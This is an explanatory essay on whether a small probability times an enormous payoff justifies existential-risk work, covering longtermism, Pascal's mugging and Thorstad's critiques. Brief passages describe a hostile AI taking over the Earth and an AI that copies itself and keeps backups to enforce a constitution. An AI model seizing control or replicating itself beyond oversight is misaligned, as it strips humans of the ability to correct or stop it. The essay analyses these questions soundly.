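# Can a huge payoff times a modest probability justify work on existential risk?

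## The argument and the terms it uses

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. The causes most often suggested are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some governments, donors and researchers pay for work that might make such an event less likely. One argument for that work is that a very large number of people may live in the future if humanity survives, so multiplying even a small reduction in the probability of catastrophe by the value of that future gives a large expected benefit. Bostrom (2013) writes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Critics reply that anyone can reach almost any conclusion this way by assuming a large enough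 payoff. Defenders reply that the case for the work still holds with finite, ordinary numbers.

The most developed version of the argument comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends the stronger view that those effects are the main priority, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives an example. Suppose a space agency spent $1.2 billion to find every remaining asteroid wider than 10 kilometres. On the estimate in the summary, the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years would fall by 1 in 300 billion, a change nobody could ever observe. If the expected future population is 10²⁴, that reduction would save about 3 trillion lives in expectation, or roughly 300,000 for each $100. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for doing good in the near term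 is the antimalarial bednet, which saves a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives for each $100. On these figures, the asteroid search saves about twelve million times as many lives per dollar as bednets.

### Expected value and the premises

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates this with a game that costs a dollar to play and pays either nothing or three dollars, with equal chances. The game is worth 0 × ½ + 3 × ½ = $1.50, so the expected gain after paying the dollar is 50 cents. If the prize falls to two dollars, the expected gain is zero and it makes no difference whether one plays.

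Someone who takes the bet once either loses a dollar or gains two, and 50 cents is the average gain per round over many rounds. Human extinction can happen only once, so a long-run average is not by itself a reason to rank choices about extinction by expected value. Orthodox decision theory still ranks one-off choices that way, using a person's own degrees of belief, or credences, as the probabilities.

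V is the payoff, meaning the value of averting the catastrophe, counted in lives or money. Δp is the marginal probability, meaning the amount by which the work lowers the probability of catastrophe.

1. An existential catastrophe is possible.
2. Averting it would secure a payoff V.
3. The work in question lowers the probability of the catastrophe by Δp.
4. People should rank their options by expected value.
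5. Δp × V is greater than the expected value of anything else the same money or time could do.
6. So the work is the best use of that money or time.

This is close to what Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call the standard argument. They caution that the conclusion concerns how valuable the options are on present evidence and leaves open what anyone has a duty to do. When the probabilities are minute, premise 4 is the one philosophers dispute most. Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but it makes the test a comparison, so even an enormous product of probability and payoff can lose. If $100 of the work saved 0.02 lives in expectation, bednets would beat it, however large V was.

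Nobody knows V, though, and so a single number will not do. A person can instead list the sizes that the payoff might have and give each a credence. The expected value of the work becomes

Δp × (q₁V₁ + q₂V₂ + …)

where each q is the credence that the payoff really has the size V beside it, given that humanity gets past the catastrophe. The credences add up to 1. The formula counts catastrophe itself as zero and assumes that the work helps equally whichever future follows. Some of the Vs could be negative, since a few philosophers doubt that human extinction would be bad.

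An example with a Δp of one in a million and three possible futures shows how the sum behaves. The two larger populations come from Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios. The credences are invented, except the 0.01% for the Milky Way, which they use as an example of a very low credence.

| What survival secures | Credence (q) | Lives (V) | q × V | Δp × q × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people alive now and no long future | 90% | 8 × 10⁹ | 7.2 × 10⁹ | 7,200 lives |
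| A long future on Earth | 9.99% | 10¹⁴ | about 10¹³ | about 10 million lives |
| Settlement of the Milky Way | 0.01% | 10³⁶ | 10³² | 10²⁶ lives |

Almost all of the total comes from the bottom row. Without it, the expected benefit drops from 10²⁶ lives to about 10 million, and without the middle row as well, it drops to 7,200. Greaves and MacAskill observe of their own estimates that the largest scenario to which a person gives any credence tends to determine the sum, and that how the remaining credence is spread over smaller scenarios hardly matters. So two people who disagree only about whether the credence in the bottom row should be 0.01% or zero will get totals that differ by a factor of ten billion billion.

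### What "a modest probability" can mean

The "modest probability" in the argument can mean the baseline risk, the marginal probability or the credence in the payoff. Much of the dispute about existential risk arises because people defend one of these when their critics have attacked another.

The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody does the work in question. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* defends AI safety by arguing that this risk is not tiny. Its author asked people in the field how likely they thought human extinction was within a decade, and they gave answers such as 10%, 20%, 50% and occasionally 99%. The author's own guess is perhaps 1%, which is still an ordinary number, about the share of Americans in prison or jail at any given time. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, also uses 1% as the threshold, arguing that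 a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to warrant urgent research and precautions.

Both may well be right about that, but the baseline risk is not in the formula. It only limits how large Δp can be, since no work can remove more risk than there is. One reader of Chappell's post accepted the 1% for the sake of argument but still rejected AI safety work, arguing that most of the research has no measurable effect on the risk. That is an objection to premise 3, and a higher baseline risk does not answer it.

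Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, illustrates the point with a story ("p(doom)" is slang for the baseline risk). At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley says he can make the coin land heads, and will do it in exchange for your wallet. You think this is absurdly unlikely. The stranger replies that the danger he is offering to remove has a probability of 50%. He is right about that, but it gives you no reason to hand over your wallet, because the chance that doing so changes how the coin lands is still minute.

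Thornley does not conclude that AI safety work is hopeless. He thinks most people are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so their chance of making a difference is far better than the stranger's. That is a fair reason to reject an astronomically small figure, but it is far from enough to estimate the actual one. He also accepts a commenter's point that people who might avert a catastrophe might instead cause one, so Δp has to be the net effect.

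The two probabilities can be far apart. In a made-up example, the baseline risk is 10% and a field of 10,000 people reduces it to 9%. An average member's share of that one-percentage-point reduction is one in a million, so "10%" and "one in a million" both accurately describe the same situation.

In the formula, q is the credence in the payoff. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* identifies it as the probability that critics of longtermism usually have in mind, the chance that the future will contain septillions of people. The commenter adds that a high risk of extinction soon makes so populous a future less likely, so the defence from baseline risk helps the critics. But q already assumes that humanity survives the catastrophe in question, so a high risk this century lowers q only if it is a sign of more danger afterwards. The commenter is still right that evidence about extinction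 is not evidence for a vast future, and Thorstad (2025), in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, complains that people often assign nontrivial credences to enormous stakes without offering much new evidence for them.

### Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and house insurance

Critics often compare the argument to one that Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, left among the notes for his *Pensées*. Pascal did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that belief is the better bet. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God brings an infinite reward if he does, and every other outcome has some finite value (f₁, f₂ or f₃):

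- Wager for God: ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞
- Wager against God: f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite

An infinite reward therefore outweighs any finite loss, whatever the reward's probability p, as long as p is above zero and not infinitesimal. A probability of one half gives the same answer as one in a trillion. The best-known objection is that rival gods could offer the same reward for incompatible beliefs.

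*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) replaces the infinite payoff in Pascal's wager with a finite one. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the simulation we supposedly live in to kill 3^^^^3 people. The number is written in the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, in which each added arrow repeats the operation before it. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987. Even 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three and so on) containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

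Yudkowsky's worry was about how to assign probabilities. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the preference for simple theories, halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. But 3^^^^3 takes only six characters to write, so a threat can grow enormously while its description barely lengthens, and the penalty for complexity is too small to offset the larger threat. Yudkowsky would not have paid, and said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality. But he worried that an AI built to follow the calculation would pay, and he said he had no satisfactory solution.

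Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts him, and doubts him more as the promised sum rises. The mugger then claims magical powers, which he says are "strictly finite", and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would be an even trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal can now expect to gain 100 happy days for giving up one. He has agreed that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, so he hands over the wallet.

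Bostrom's number, 10¹⁸ days, is far smaller than Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3. Pascal could have justified refusing Bostrom's mugger by assigning the offer a probability a little over a hundred times lower, and sixty bits of complexity are enough to push a probability below one in 10¹⁸. The mugger could raise his offer, which is why Pascal, in Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), at first refuses to name any odds until he has heard the reward. No probability that anyone could write out in digits would be small enough to justify refusing 3^^^^3.

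If a homeowner faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would destroy a $300,000 house, the expected loss is $300 a year. Insurance that costs $400 a year loses the homeowner a little money on average, but buying it is sensible because losing the house would hurt far more than 750 times as much as losing the premium. Even much smaller probabilities can justify action. Lewis points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely insure or guard against one-in-a-million risks without anyone suspecting a trick. Insurers also have records of past fires, so an error in the 1 in 1,000 estimate tends to show up in their accounts, whereas Pascal has nothing to check his estimate of one in 10 quadrillion against.

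| Case | Probability | Payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| House insurance | 1 in 1,000 | $300,000 | $300 |
| Asteroid search | 1 in 300 billion | 10²⁴ lives | about 3 trillion lives |
| Bostrom's mugging | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ happy days | 100 happy days |
| Pascal's wager | anything above zero | infinite | infinite |

The asteroid search is hard to classify. Its probability is about 30,000 times higher than the mugger's and 300 million times lower than the fire's. Its payoff is larger than the mugger's, but asteroids are real. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, presents a similarly intermediate case, in which the mugger stops claiming magic powers and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future. The same difficulty arises in scientific work. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) multiplies the probability of a hypothetical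 risk by its impact, and finds that credences a thousand times lower than the author's would still justify research, unless worries about Pascal's mugging force a drastic reduction. The paper recommends putting bounds on both factors and looking for other hypotheses with equally large products before acting on the result.

### Who is deciding

Greaves and Tarsney say the argument applies to policymakers, philanthropists who are free to support any cause, and talented people choosing a career. Each group would put different numbers into the premises.

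A government can spend billions and regulate, so its Δp may be large enough to state in fractions of a percentage point. It answers to living taxpayers, so it may decide to count only them in V. The standard argument also commits governments to less than its terms suggest. Greaves and Tarsney observe that it covers only the next increment of spending, and that it is consistent with further spending bringing no gains once the world spends, say, 2% of its income on these risks.

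A donor's Δp will look negligible, but that alone is no objection. If $10 billion reduced the risk by one percentage point and every dollar helped equally, a gift of $10,000 would reduce it by one in a hundred million, which is the same reduction per dollar. Premise 5 is harder for the donor to satisfy, because the same gift could go to bednets.

A person choosing a career commits decades of work and cannot easily divide them among many causes, as a donor can divide gifts. The change in probability, Δp, depends on that person's abilities and on who would otherwise take the job. One of Thornley's readers asked how large Δp must be to justify a whole career, given that people respond to many unlikely dangers with nothing more demanding than wearing a seat belt. The formula alone cannot answer this, because the answer also depends on what else the person would have done with those years.

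## How large the payoff is said to be

If V counts only people alive today, averting human extinction saves about 8 billion (8 × 10⁹) lives. Every larger estimate adds people who do not exist yet, so it depends on figures for how long humanity will last and how many people will be alive at once. It also depends on the ethical assumption that those people's lives count.

Bostrom states that assumption. He supposes that a life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. He calls this the simplest case and says that one could relax it. Readers who see nothing good in creating a new happy person will reject the last part, so for them V stays near 8 billion lives however long humanity might have lasted.

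Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history, which could continue for another billion years.

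### From eight billion lives to 10⁵²

Bostrom's paper gives three estimates of how much life that longer history could contain. Some are in years of life, which the table converts to lives at 100 years each.

| What V counts | Main assumptions | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | No future generations | 8 × 10⁹ |
| Humans on Earth | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans in space | 10³⁴ years of life in the part of the universe our descendants could reach | 10³² |
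| Minds run as software | 10⁵⁴ years of experience in computers instead of brains | 10⁵² |

The Earth figure assumes a population of a billion lasting a billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives. The population is a cautious assumption, since it is an eighth of today's, but the duration is less cautious. Greaves and MacAskill collect several benchmarks for how long humanity might last. The age of our species suggests at least another 87,000 years if only natural causes could end it, mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Bostrom uses the longest of these, and using the shortest instead would reduce the total by a factor of more than ten thousand.

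Bostrom calls 10³⁴ years of life a lower bound for a civilisation that spreads into space. His *How big is the cosmic endowment* shows how such a figure comes about, starting with a population of a billion on each habitable planet for a billion years. Taking apart uninhabitable planets to build Earth-like ones, or packing people more densely, would raise the number by at least a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Living in O'Neill cylinders (large rotating habitats) would add many more orders of magnitude.

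Moving from biological minds to minds run on computers multiplies the total by another 10²⁰, more than either of the earlier steps. This assumes that a computer can run a human-like mind, that such a mind has experiences worth counting, and that our descendants build computers on an astronomical scale. Bostrom took the estimate from his 2003 paper and considers it a lower bound too, since a civilisation whose technology approached the limits of known physics could run far more minds. Other writers give higher figures, such as the 10⁵⁸ people cited in *Strong longtermism is simply correct*.

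Greaves and MacAskill use scenarios from *How many lives does the future hold*, in which Newberry multiplies a duration by the number of people each region could support.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
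| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The biological total for the Milky Way is 10,000 times Bostrom's lower bound for the whole reachable universe, so even estimates of the same kind do not agree closely. The evidence behind them is also uneven. For Earth, Greaves and MacAskill cite fossils and a United Nations projection of about 11 billion people by 2100. For the galaxy, they cite at least 250 million rocky planets at a habitable distance from their stars and the absence of any known scientific obstacle to settling them. They ask how surprised you would be to learn that our descendants had spread across many solar systems, compared with winning the lottery. That is a fair reason not to set the credence in settlement at zero, but it is not evidence that anyone would fill the galaxy to capacity, as the 10³⁶ estimate requires.

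The case for a large V doesn't depend on humanity settling space. The Global Priorities Institute summary assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts for the Earth's remaining billion years, with ten billion lives per century. That is 10⁷ centuries × 10¹⁰ lives × 0.001, or 10¹⁴ lives in expectation.

### Bostrom's two multiplications

Bostrom multiplies two of his totals by very small reductions in risk. He begins with the 10¹⁶ lives on Earth and a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸:

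10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

He describes this as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives, and on his assumptions that is correct.

He then turns to the 10⁵² lives as software and gives that estimate a 1% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. The reduction in risk is now one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰:

10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

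That is 10²¹ times a billion lives. Bostrom's published figure is "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰ lives and too low by a factor of ten billion. The error understates his case but doesn't change his conclusion. He is comparing the reduction in risk with saving a billion lives outright, and the reduction would still be worth more if his published figure were ten billion times too high.

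Bostrom derives from these products a rule he calls maxipok: choose whatever gives humanity the best chance of an "OK outcome", meaning a future without an existential catastrophe. He intends it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and even for them he calls it at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". He accepts that there are other moral ends, but thinks the rule is useful for setting priorities because altruism is too scarce to waste on inefficient projects. He distinguishes maxipok from maximin, which favors the action with the best worst case. The worst case is always that everyone dies soon whatever we do, so following maximin would mean enjoying the time we have left.

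### If every century is dangerous

Bostrom's calculations use a reduction in the total risk of losing the future at any time in the next billion years, but work done today mostly affects the risk over the next few decades. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out what happens if humanity survives this century but faces the same danger in every later one.

Let r be the risk of extinction in each century, and let v be the value of a century that humanity survives. The expected value of the future is then

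v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, roughly the level that many people worried about existential risk assign to this century, the whole future is worth 4v. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that some work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it secures the century itself, worth v, and the expected value of everything afterwards, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together those come to v/r, so the work is worth

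f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and eliminating this century's risk is worth one extra century. In the notation used so far, f × r is Δp and v/r is V. At a constant 20% risk, V is therefore five centuries' worth of value.

Bostrom assumes Earth has a billion people in each century, so V falls from 10¹⁶ lives to 5 × 10⁹. Cutting this century's risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 50 lives in expectation instead of 100 million. But with ten billion people in each century, cutting this century's risk by a full percentage point would still save 500 million lives in expectation.

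Later centuries may be better or more populous than this one. If value grows linearly, so that the centuries are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, getting through this century secures v/r² and the work is worth f × v/r. At a 20% risk, the work is worth at most 5v, even if it removes this century's risk entirely. *High risk, low reward* also considers faster growth. One would expect cubic growth if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. The figures below are for a 10% cut in this century's risk (f = 0.1).

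| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75,000,000v |

Growth makes the work more valuable in every column, but it helps least where the risk is high, because humanity is unlikely to survive into the later centuries. Assuming that work today lowers the risk in all future centuries doesn't raise the value much either. If the risk starts at 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45v.

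*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that a civilisation need not last long to be worth a great deal. Even if a spacefaring civilisation were certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years, it might first learn to create enormous numbers of happy digital minds, which would make later centuries worth far more than in any row of the table. At a 20% risk per century, however, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 2 in 10 billion, so nearly all of the value would have to arrive within the first few centuries.

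Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, puts the same difficulty in terms of cumulative risk, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe over a long period. If each century has a risk r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, r must satisfy

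(1 − r)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 10⁻⁸

which gives a risk of at most 1.8 in a million per century. Thorstad's own figure is 1.6 in a million, and the difference does not matter. Either way the risk would have to be about a hundred thousand times lower than 20%. So a change of 10⁻⁸ in cumulative risk, which sounds trivial, can require a drastic change in the risk of each century. Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false, and calls it misleading because people today have little control over the risk a million years from now.

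The estimated value of actual proposals depends heavily on the level of future risk, which nobody has measured. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1%, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years with ten billion people. One of their three models of the biological risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad added a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, and the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the spending would lower the risk in this century only, the cost reached $35,000 to $100,000. With a total risk of 1% per century instead, and the benefit still confined to this century, it was $1,800 to $5,000. He puts the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life.

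Thorstad also objects to the population figures because the number of people a planet could hold is a poor guide to how many will live there. Women worldwide averaged more than five children in 1965 and average about 2.3 now, and in most developed countries the figure has been below two for decades. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears extended those trends and project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. That would make V about three times the number of people alive today.

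I would not put much weight on a projection that runs for centuries from a few decades of falling birth rates.

Thorstad asks readers to remain somewhat uncertain about the projection. Groups that have many children might come to make up more of the population, or technology might make raising children easier, although he notes that washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. He also makes a more modest point that is harder to dismiss, which is that even someone who doubts the projection has no reason to expect the population to stay close to the maximum a planet or a galaxy could support.

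### The time of perils

The simple model assumes that existential risk stays the same for ever, which many people worried about that risk reject. They think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many planets gain the power to destroy themselves, and that some learn to limit it while others perish.

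*High risk, low reward* illustrates why the length of the dangerous period matters. If you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long and happy life if you survive, you should do a great deal to get through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do today, and you may as well enjoy the time you have.

Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, counting this one, and s in every century afterwards. Work that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

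f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the value added during the dangerous centuries, and it cannot exceed f × v. The part after it is the value added by the safe period. The work raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r, but humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries to reach a safe future worth v(1 − s)/s. For a 10% cut in a 20% risk, the results are as follows.

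| Later risk per century (s) | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but its table and formula give 16.) All of these values are far below Bostrom's. For humanity to get most of his billion years on average, the later risk would have to be around one in ten million per century, which would give about 63% of them.

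So V can be very large only if the danger ends soon and almost completely. People who put the present risk at 20% mostly blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. That is a reason to doubt that the danger will end, unless they have grounds to think that humanity's ability to control technology will grow faster than the technology's power.

Sagan hoped for wisdom, and the philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea by comparing humanity to an adolescent who may grow up to be patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that neither explains how these virtues would reduce the risk by enough. He tries to quantify the effect of unity. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would have about twenty times as many people to protect, so its reasons to prevent extinction would become at most twenty times stronger. That is a large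 improvement, but far too small to turn a 20% risk into one in a million.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that a rational society would spend more and more on safety as it grows richer, because extra consumption matters less to people and their lives become more worth protecting. In his model, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero, much as some economists think pollution rises and later falls as countries grow rich. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two doubts. In Aschenbrenner's model consumption causes the risk, whereas the risks that worry people most, from AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology. Some safety technology is also dangerous in itself. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the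 best possible amount on safety, which is hard to reconcile with the usual complaint that they spend far too little.

Settling other planets would protect against local disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, which are very unlikely to hit two planets at about the same time. But Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a Martian colony would hold out against a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars might be much safer, because any attack would take years to reach them. One commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* thinks this is the stronger reply, arguing that the chance of losing every settlement soon becomes negligible once there are many. Thorstad answers that such colonies are many millennia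 away, and the dangerous period would have to last until then.

The remaining argument is that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a system able to manage every other risk. *Contra Thorstad* relies on this argument, which Thorstad's paper leaves aside as too large to settle there. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how it might work. An AI assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself, keep backups in many places and reload the original to check that its goals had not changed. Star systems might also be easy to defend because attacking across light years is difficult, so whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely.

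This is the only one of the four arguments with a mechanism that could lower risk both soon and permanently, but nobody has shown that such a system would work. It also changes the original argument, as another commenter on *Contra Thorstad* observes. Averting a catastrophe now secures the payoff only if people also build a technology that removes nearly all other risks and use it well. Anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible will see little reason to expect that. Some defenders answer that even a 1% credence in the time of perils would be enough. They are right that certainty is unnecessary, but V then depends on a credence for which there is very little evidence.

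### Futures between catastrophe and the best outcome

A permanently safe civilisation might still waste most of its potential. The estimates of 10³² or more lives assume that our descendants use much of the reachable universe to support good lives. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the value of the future could fall almost anywhere between nothing and the best possible outcome, and that maxipok is therefore the wrong rule even for someone who cares mainly about the far future.

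The paper separates two ways of improving the future. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁ has a total effect of

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

where the part before the plus sign comes from a change in the risk and the rest from a change in the quality of the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose that a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would also make the future 5% worse by entrenching authoritarian control. With K₀ set at 100, doing without the government gives 0.99 × 100 = 99, and having it gives 1 × 95 = 95. Maxipok recommends the government, because it looks only at P.

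Bostrom anticipated the problem when he wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. He has also suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best one. *Beyond Existential Risk* responds with the example of an immortal dictator, who might discover what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Even without a dictator, groups with different values could divide up space, and the total value would then depend on how much each group controlled.

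Futures would also be nearly all-or-nothing if value had a ceiling that most surviving civilisations reached. Many people would place that ceiling near a free and happy society of a hundred billion people, and would not gamble such a society for a tiny chance of something better. But a ceiling that low would keep V from growing in proportion to the number of lives, so the steps from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵² lives would add very little. *Beyond Existential Risk* raises a worse difficulty, which is that it seems wrong to put a similar limit on how bad a future could be. If suffering could fill all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach, while goodness stopped at about one happy society, a chance of more than about one in 10²² of the worst outcome would make human survival bad in expectation.

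Apart from that case, these arguments reduce V much less than Thorstad's do. If our descendants wasted nine-tenths of what they could reach, 10⁵² lives would become 10⁵¹. These arguments matter more for premise 5, the claim that the work does more good than any alternative, because improving K is also worth more if the future is vast. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, making the surviving futures 1% better is worth as much as lowering the risk by 0.8 percentage points. The paper suggests, among other measures, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and clauses that force governments to renew major treaties periodically. The effect of either on K is as hard to estimate as Δp.

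## The objection that the product can be made to mean anything

Estimates of V range from 8 billion lives to 10⁵² and beyond, so critics say the product can support any answer. In 2026, several of them made similar complaints about AI.

The writer Cory Doctorow compares the case for AI safety to Pascal's wager in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). On stage with him in Montreal, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had insisted that the possibility of disaster from superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He writes that people have spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to create such an AI, and that if the next few trillion fail too, believers can always ask for more. That money went to building AI, whereas Bengio wants protection from it, so the spending doesn't count against his argument. But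 the question is still fair to ask of Bengio, because if the chance of catastrophe is small, both sides would expect a decade without one, and neither would have to concede when it passed.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, expresses risk as the product of the probability of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and the vulnerability of that value. He takes the exposure to be every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. "That's a lot of exposure!" he writes, adding that more mundane losses are far more likely. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the way AI researchers trade estimates of doom to venture capital, where investors fund ten extravagant plans because one might succeed. Investors, however, find out which plans failed. Other critics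 attack the probability instead of the payoff. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the risk launder "vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification".

Complaints like these rest on four separate objections to the product: that the speaker can give V any value, that an infinite V makes it impossible to rank options, that an equally good story supports the opposite action, and that accepting the argument would require ruinous sacrifices from people now alive.

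### A payoff that anyone can choose

Suppose a project costs $1 billion. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so the same money spent on them would save 250,000 lives. The table shows how many lives the project would save in expectation. The three values of V are the number of people alive today, Bostrom's estimate of the number of lives possible in a billion years on Earth, and his estimate of 10⁵² lives as software, discounted for the 1% chance he gives it of being right.

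| Reduction in risk (Δp) | V = 8 × 10⁹ | V = 10¹⁶ | V = 10⁵⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 8 million | 10¹³ | 10⁴⁷ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 80 | 100 million | 10⁴² |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0001 | 10³⁰ |

With V at 10⁵⁰, the project beats bednets in every row, even when it barely lowers the risk. With V at 8 billion, it wins only if it lowers the risk by more than about one in 32,000. So when Δp is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻²⁰, you can predict a person's verdict on the project from the V they prefer.

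In the top row, by contrast, the project wins whichever V one chooses. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives an example that belongs in the first cell of that row. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety, although he did not know how worried he should be. He writes that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That figure counts only people alive now, so it does not depend on a convenient choice of V. It is doubtful, though, whether mathematicians could lower the risk by that much.

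Correcting Bostrom's error of a factor of ten billion doesn't change his conclusion. That might be a sign of strength if he had measured the reduction in risk, but he picked 10⁻²⁰ to illustrate how small a reduction would be enough. A reduction of 10⁻³⁰ would still have given him 10²⁰ lives, far more than the billion he was comparing it with. The size of the product therefore doesn't show whether any actual project was worth funding.

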